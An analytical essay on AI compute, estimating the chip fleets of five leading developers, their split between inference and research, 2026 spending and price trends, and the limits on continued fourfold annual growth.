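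*The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes the falling price of benchmark scores to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. In a report described in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI assumed a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job, and accounted for the number of tokens each model uses. OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, at $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score at $0.0004 per question. Few real customers switch so readily, and developers may have trained newer models for these particular tests.

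Cheaper computation cannot account for most of a 13-fold annual fall in price. Compute per dollar has improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year since 2023, which is only about a sixth of that fall on a logarithmic scale. Inference hardware has improved faster than this figure suggests, because memory has improved as well. The rest of the fall comes from smaller models, better training methods, shorter answers and thinner margins, but we cannot tell from the price how much each contributed.

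Competition probably has a noticeable effect on prices. Emberson and Roodman found that, averaged over the five benchmarks, the cost of a given score fell by 66 percent a quarter when a model first reached that score and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. They suggest, but did not test, that the first developer to reach a new level can charge extra until rivals catch up. If so, part of the early fall in price came from shrinking profits, and compute per answer fell more slowly than price.

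## Total inference compute and its share

Using less compute per answer does not necessarily reduce total inference compute, because customers may ask for many more answers. No developer publishes how many operations it uses to serve users. Analysts therefore use a developer's electricity consumption, cloud bill or suppliers' chip sales to estimate how many chips it runs, and then use its financial accounts to divide those chips between customers and R&D.

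### OpenAI's fleet in gigawatts

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its total capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into H100e.

The calculation depends on whether the power figures cover only the computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent chance that they cover only the equipment. If they cover the whole building, the equipment would draw the stated figure divided by 1.1 to 1.7, and OpenAI would have had just over a million H100e at the end of 2025, which Epoch considers surprisingly low.

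A server draws 1,275 watts per H100 and 1,833 watts per GB200. Other computing equipment in the building adds about 14 percent, bringing the totals to 1,453 and 2,090 watts. Each GB200 counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e). One megawatt can therefore power about 690 H100e with H100s, 1,210 with GB200s, or 340 with the older A100s.

OpenAI has not said which chips it uses, so Epoch assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. Cloud contracts usually last several years, so chips from earlier years stay in the fleet.

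| End of year | Power | Estimated fleet (H100e) | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 920 |

Power roughly tripled each year, but computing capacity grew about fourfold because newer chips do more work per watt. In 2025, OpenAI added 1.3 gigawatts and about 1.36 million H100e, or 1,040 per megawatt. This ratio is consistent with Blackwell chips using about two-thirds of the new power.

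The 90 percent range for the end of 2025 is 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e. If all 1.9 gigawatts had gone to one type of chip, the fleet would have been 1.3 million H100e with H100s or 2.3 million with GB200s. The range is therefore almost as wide as it would be with no information about which chips were used.

#### The cloud bill as a check

Epoch also estimated the fleet from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. These are annual totals, so they have to be converted to a rate of spending at the end of each year. If spending grew steadily, it had reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Dividing this by the 8,760 hours in a year and by a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour gives roughly Epoch's result, 1.64 million H100e.

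This is within 6 percent of the estimate from power. The gap is larger for 2024, when the estimate from the bill is 506,000 H100e and the estimate from power is 384,000. The two are still compatible, because the range for the bill estimate that year is 297,000 to 773,000. Epoch prefers the power method because it needs fewer assumptions.

Nvidia's accounts provide a weaker check. The company told investors that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue through cloud providers. OpenAI's estimated fleet is about 13 percent of the more than 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

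### The five largest fleets

Epoch AI has made similar estimates for four other developers. The evidence for each is quite different.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% range, 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
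| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements about its data centers |

Epoch AI's announcement of these estimates put SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, at 615,000 H100 equivalents. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about four times the total a year earlier. OpenAI probably had the most, but its range overlaps so much with DeepMind's that their order is uncertain.

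Anthropic's figure depends on a memo from OpenAI to its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a motive to understate it, so Epoch allows for 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. About half of this power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which give about 750 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia and Google chips, which give about 980. Multiplying the average of 865 by 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e.

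Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, or 45 percent using the $7.33 billion in Anthropic's prospectus, while the memo puts its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips, which could explain the gap. The size of its data centers supports a higher total than the bill suggests. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana had about 470,000 H100e by itself at the end of 2025, and a second site in Mississippi had perhaps 200,000, so a total above a million is believable once the chips Anthropic rents elsewhere are added.

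#### Models that other companies host

Customers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which run the models on chips in their own data centers. It is debatable whether these chips belong to the developer's fleet, because the developer earns money from them but may not be able to move them to research.

Epoch follows each company's accounting when deciding which chips to count. Anthropic pays for the hosted compute and records all the revenue from it, so its total includes the hosted chips, which make up roughly 10 percent. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the hosted compute and recorded only a fifth of the revenue, so its total leaves out Microsoft's chips, which may equal up to 25 percent of OpenAI's fleet.

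The two totals therefore cover different things. If both included hosted chips, OpenAI's total could have been as high as 2.2 million H100e, which is 1.8 times Anthropic's rather than the 1.5 times implied by the table. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's service, which strengthens the case for leaving that service's chips out of OpenAI's total.

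#### Laboratories inside larger companies

Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use. For DeepMind, Epoch starts from the 5 million H100e that Google owned at the end of 2025 and estimates that 69 percent were installed and running. Google has said that about half its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. That half includes business customers' use of Gemini, Google's family of models, and Epoch guesses that such use takes 35 percent of it. It guesses that DeepMind takes 57 percent of the other half:

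DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 46%

Both guesses could easily be wrong. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40 percent of Google's compute. Training does not count as cloud business, so this would leave only a tenth of Google's compute for the free Gemini app, search, advertising and all other internal uses. Either SemiAnalysis's figure is too high or the half-and-half split measures something other than chip capacity.

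It is hard to estimate how many of Meta's chips its AI laboratory uses, because the systems that choose advertisements and posts are also large transformers that need many chips. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. Epoch estimates that the laboratory uses about half of Meta's running chips, with a range of a third to four-fifths, and calls the estimate rough. It adds about 90,000 H100e for capacity that Meta may have been renting.

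### Research and customers

OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its compute budget on R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025. If the same shares applied to its chips at the end of each year, the number serving users grew nearly ninefold, from about 100,000 H100e to 870,000, while the number used for R&D grew threefold. Inference would then account for most of the growth in OpenAI's fleet.

Inference's share of Anthropic's compute spending has fallen. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving paying and free users took at most 49 percent of that spending in the first half of 2025 and 34 percent in the first half of 2026.

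The change is surprising because Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, while the cost of serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold. More efficient models explain part of the gap. Anthropic also says it lacks the compute to meet customer demand, so a shortage of chips held serving costs down. OpenAI has around a billion users, many of whom pay nothing, which may be why inference takes a larger share of its compute.

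These percentages count developers' use of finished models for their own research as R&D, although it is also inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this use is growing quickly at OpenAI, where researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. Anthropic's R&D total for 2026 includes its own use of Claude. If that use made up a fifth of the R&D total, all inference would account for about 47 percent of Anthropic's compute spending, compared with 34 percent for customer inference alone.

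### Spending in 2026

Anthropic's spending on compute has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than in the first half of that year. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025.

Spending is an unreliable guide to capacity because its growth understated capacity growth in 2025 and overstated it in 2026. In 2025, OpenAI's compute spending grew 2.4-fold while its capacity grew 4.5-fold, partly because Blackwell chips did more work per dollar. In 2026, prices rose. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill was for capacity rented at short notice, which costs more per chip.

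Google's deal with SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent, shows how large the difference can be. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month from October 2026. They are probably Blackwell chips equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, which makes the price about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Three-year contracts signed in August 2025 cost $1.30 to $1.60, so a dollar bought about three times as much compute then. The contracts differ in length and perhaps in what they include, but Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending very likely overstates the recent growth of its fleet.

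Power forecasts give a better idea of how large the labs' chip fleets will be at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic. If OpenAI used all its added power for Blackwell chips, its fleet would reach the equivalent of 5.3 million to 6.7 million H100s, three to four times its size a year earlier.

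### Tokens served

Some companies report how much text their models process, which is the most direct public measure of inference. Google said in May 2025 that its products and services were processing more than 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. By October 2025 the figure was above 1.3 quadrillion (1.3 × 10¹⁵). That month, OpenAI reported processing 6 billion tokens a minute through its developer service, or about 260 trillion a month, not counting ChatGPT.

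These token counts give only a very rough estimate of the number of chips in use. If Google's models take as much compute per token as Kimi K2.6, about 64 billion FLOP with a short context, and an H100 serving users performs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, Google's 1.3 quadrillion tokens would occupy about 320,000 H100s. When contexts are long and servers read most of them from cache, K2.6 needs about 18 billion FLOP per counted token, which would lower the estimate to about 90,000 H100s.

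Both results are well below the estimate of 1.6 million H100e for DeepMind's whole fleet. However, Google has not disclosed the size of its models, and its token count combines small models that summarise search results with large ones that write code. Growth in tokens is also a poor measure of growth in compute. Google's count rose about 50-fold in a year, far faster than its stock of chips could plausibly have grown, so the average token must now take much less compute to process.

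### Published shares of inference

Industry-wide forecasts give inference a larger share than Anthropic's accounts do. Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, forecast that inference would take about two-thirds of AI compute in 2026. McKinsey, another consulting firm, expects it to take more than half by 2030. These forecasts don't necessarily mean that inference's share will fall, because McKinsey measures the power demand of data centers in gigawatts. TrendForce, a market research firm, counts server shipments, and developers' accounts are in dollars.

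Inference's share of compute can depend on the unit used to measure it, even when nothing else changes. Suppose a developer trains on 39,500 GB200s and serves customers on 100,000 older H100s. Each group equals 100,000 H100e. The table uses the August 2025 rental prices that Epoch AI cites, $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200. It assumes the chips reach 35 percent of their 16-bit peak in training and 10 percent when serving users.

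| Unit | Inference's share |
|---|---|
| Chips shipped | 72% |
| Power | 64% |
| Rental cost | 50% |
| Peak capacity (H100e) | 50% |
| Operations performed | 22% |

Inference takes more than two-thirds or less than a quarter of this developer's compute, depending on the unit. The units would rank differently for a developer that serves customers on its newest chips, which have more memory. Inference's share of operations would still be low in most cases, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

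The forecasts also cover different companies. The five largest developers used about 38 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, based on Epoch's estimate of 16 million H100e in total. If they used half of their compute for inference, everyone else would have to use 77 percent of theirs for inference for the industry to reach Deloitte's two-thirds. This is plausible, because most other companies run models that others trained, or use AI to rank posts and advertisements. Deloitte's forecast is therefore compatible with Anthropic's 34 percent, but neither figure should be used in place of the other.

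Deloitte and McKinsey sell advice to companies deciding how much to invest in AI, and TrendForce sells market data. They may gain from forecasts of a large market, though it is hard to see why they would favour inference over training.

### Who supplies the chips

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate that 16 million were in operation assumes that chips take one quarter to install. If they take two quarters, the estimate falls to 12 million. Nvidia sold more than 60 percent of the total. Most of the rest came from Google, whose TPU chips reach the market through the chip company Broadcom, and from Amazon. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65 percent to roughly 800,000 chips, according to Epoch AI. Their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100e because the mix also shifted to more powerful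 chips.

Companies that sell compute often compete with those that buy it. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company. Anthropic's largest contracts include about $161 billion of TPU leases from Broadcom, at least $114.5 billion with Google, at least $110 billion with Amazon and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, according to Tom's Hardware. Google and SpaceXAI both compete with Anthropic, and their contracts let it use chips that their own laboratories could have used. This changes each developer's share of compute without adding to the world's supply.

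Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 would have enough memory to run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models.

### Growth rates side by side

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 5× | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's fleet (H100e) | about 4× | 2023–2025 |
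| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | 2023–2026 |
| Largest single data center | 3.3× | since August 2024 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | recent years |
| All AI chips ever sold | about 3× | 2025 |
| AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | 1.7× | recent years |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 |

The total stock of chips grew faster than quarterly sales only because sales had grown so steeply in 2023. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, chipmakers sold about 13 million that year. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, they would reach 33 million, and the stock would grow 2.7-fold. Its growth would then get closer to 2.5-fold each year. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

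### Why the rates cannot all continue

The argument that these trends must collide has four premises.

1. A training run cannot use more computing power than its developer has. If the largest runs keep growing faster than fleets, they take a rising share of them.
2. Developers cannot use more chips than exist. A fleet that grows 4-fold while the world's chips grow 2.5-fold increases its share of the world total by a factor of 1.6 every year.
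3. The supply of chips grows with spending and with performance per dollar. Growth of 1.7 times in spending and 1.49 times in performance gives 2.5, which is the measured growth in chip sales.
4. Spending on chips cannot grow much faster than the economy for long.

If all four are true, either the leading fleets' growth slows towards that of chip supply, or spending on chips grows faster until it reaches the limits of the economy. Growth in the largest training runs eventually has to slow as well.

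The second premise can hold for the shortest time. The table shows how long, from the end of 2025, each group could keep growing 4-fold a year before it needed every working AI chip in the world.

| Developers | Share at the end of 2025 | Years left if supply grows 3× | Years left if supply grows 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 18% | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| All five | 38% | 3.3 | 2.0 |

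Epoch's illustration uses the slower case, in which two companies with a combined 20 percent share grow 4-fold a year while the world's supply triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. If supply grew 2.5-fold a year instead, they would reach 80 percent in three years. In practice, their growth would slow well before that, because advertising, open models and other uses of AI also pay for chips.

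Developers could avoid the limit if the industry built chips faster. Performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so 4-fold annual growth in supply requires spending to grow 2.7-fold a year. Epoch suggests that capital spending on AI might be about $1 trillion in 2027. If it then grew 2.7-fold a year, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, around a sixth of the world's current annual output. Even if it grew only 1.7-fold a year, it would reach nearly $5 trillion in 2030. The fourth premise would fail if AI made the economy grow far faster than it ever has, which Epoch treats as the only way 4-fold growth could last.

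Funding is already becoming harder to find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June that the capital spending of five large cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth would then depend on borrowing, issuing shares or their customers' revenue. Lenders have been willing so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing for Anthropic's data centers, much of it arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply.

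Anthropic's signed contracts alone would not sustain its recent growth. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), it has committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. That is 1.8 times its annualized spending in the third quarter of 2026, but another fourfold rise would take about $158 billion. Anthropic can rent more compute at short notice, as it did that quarter, but only if a supplier has spare chips.

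The first of the four premises leaves the most room. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 7 percent of the 3.5 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI would have had in mid-2026 if its fleet was still growing 4-fold a year. Part of the fivefold growth in training compute also comes from longer runs, so the chips used in a run need to grow only 3.6-fold.

If OpenAI's fleet slowed to 2.5-fold growth and its largest run started from this 7 percent, the largest run could keep growing on the old trend for about five years before it took half the fleet. If runs also stopped getting longer, it would take half the fleet in just under three years. The record for a single run could therefore keep rising for some time after fleet growth slowed, but the developer would have to take chips from experiments or customers.

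Chips that serve customers are harder to reassign, because customers' payments cover a growing part of the compute bill. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* reports that OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year to an annual rate of over $40 billion, and that Anthropic's reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Epoch expects progress to continue after growth in the chip fleets slows, because even constant spending keeps adding chips for years and each generation of chips does more computation per dollar.
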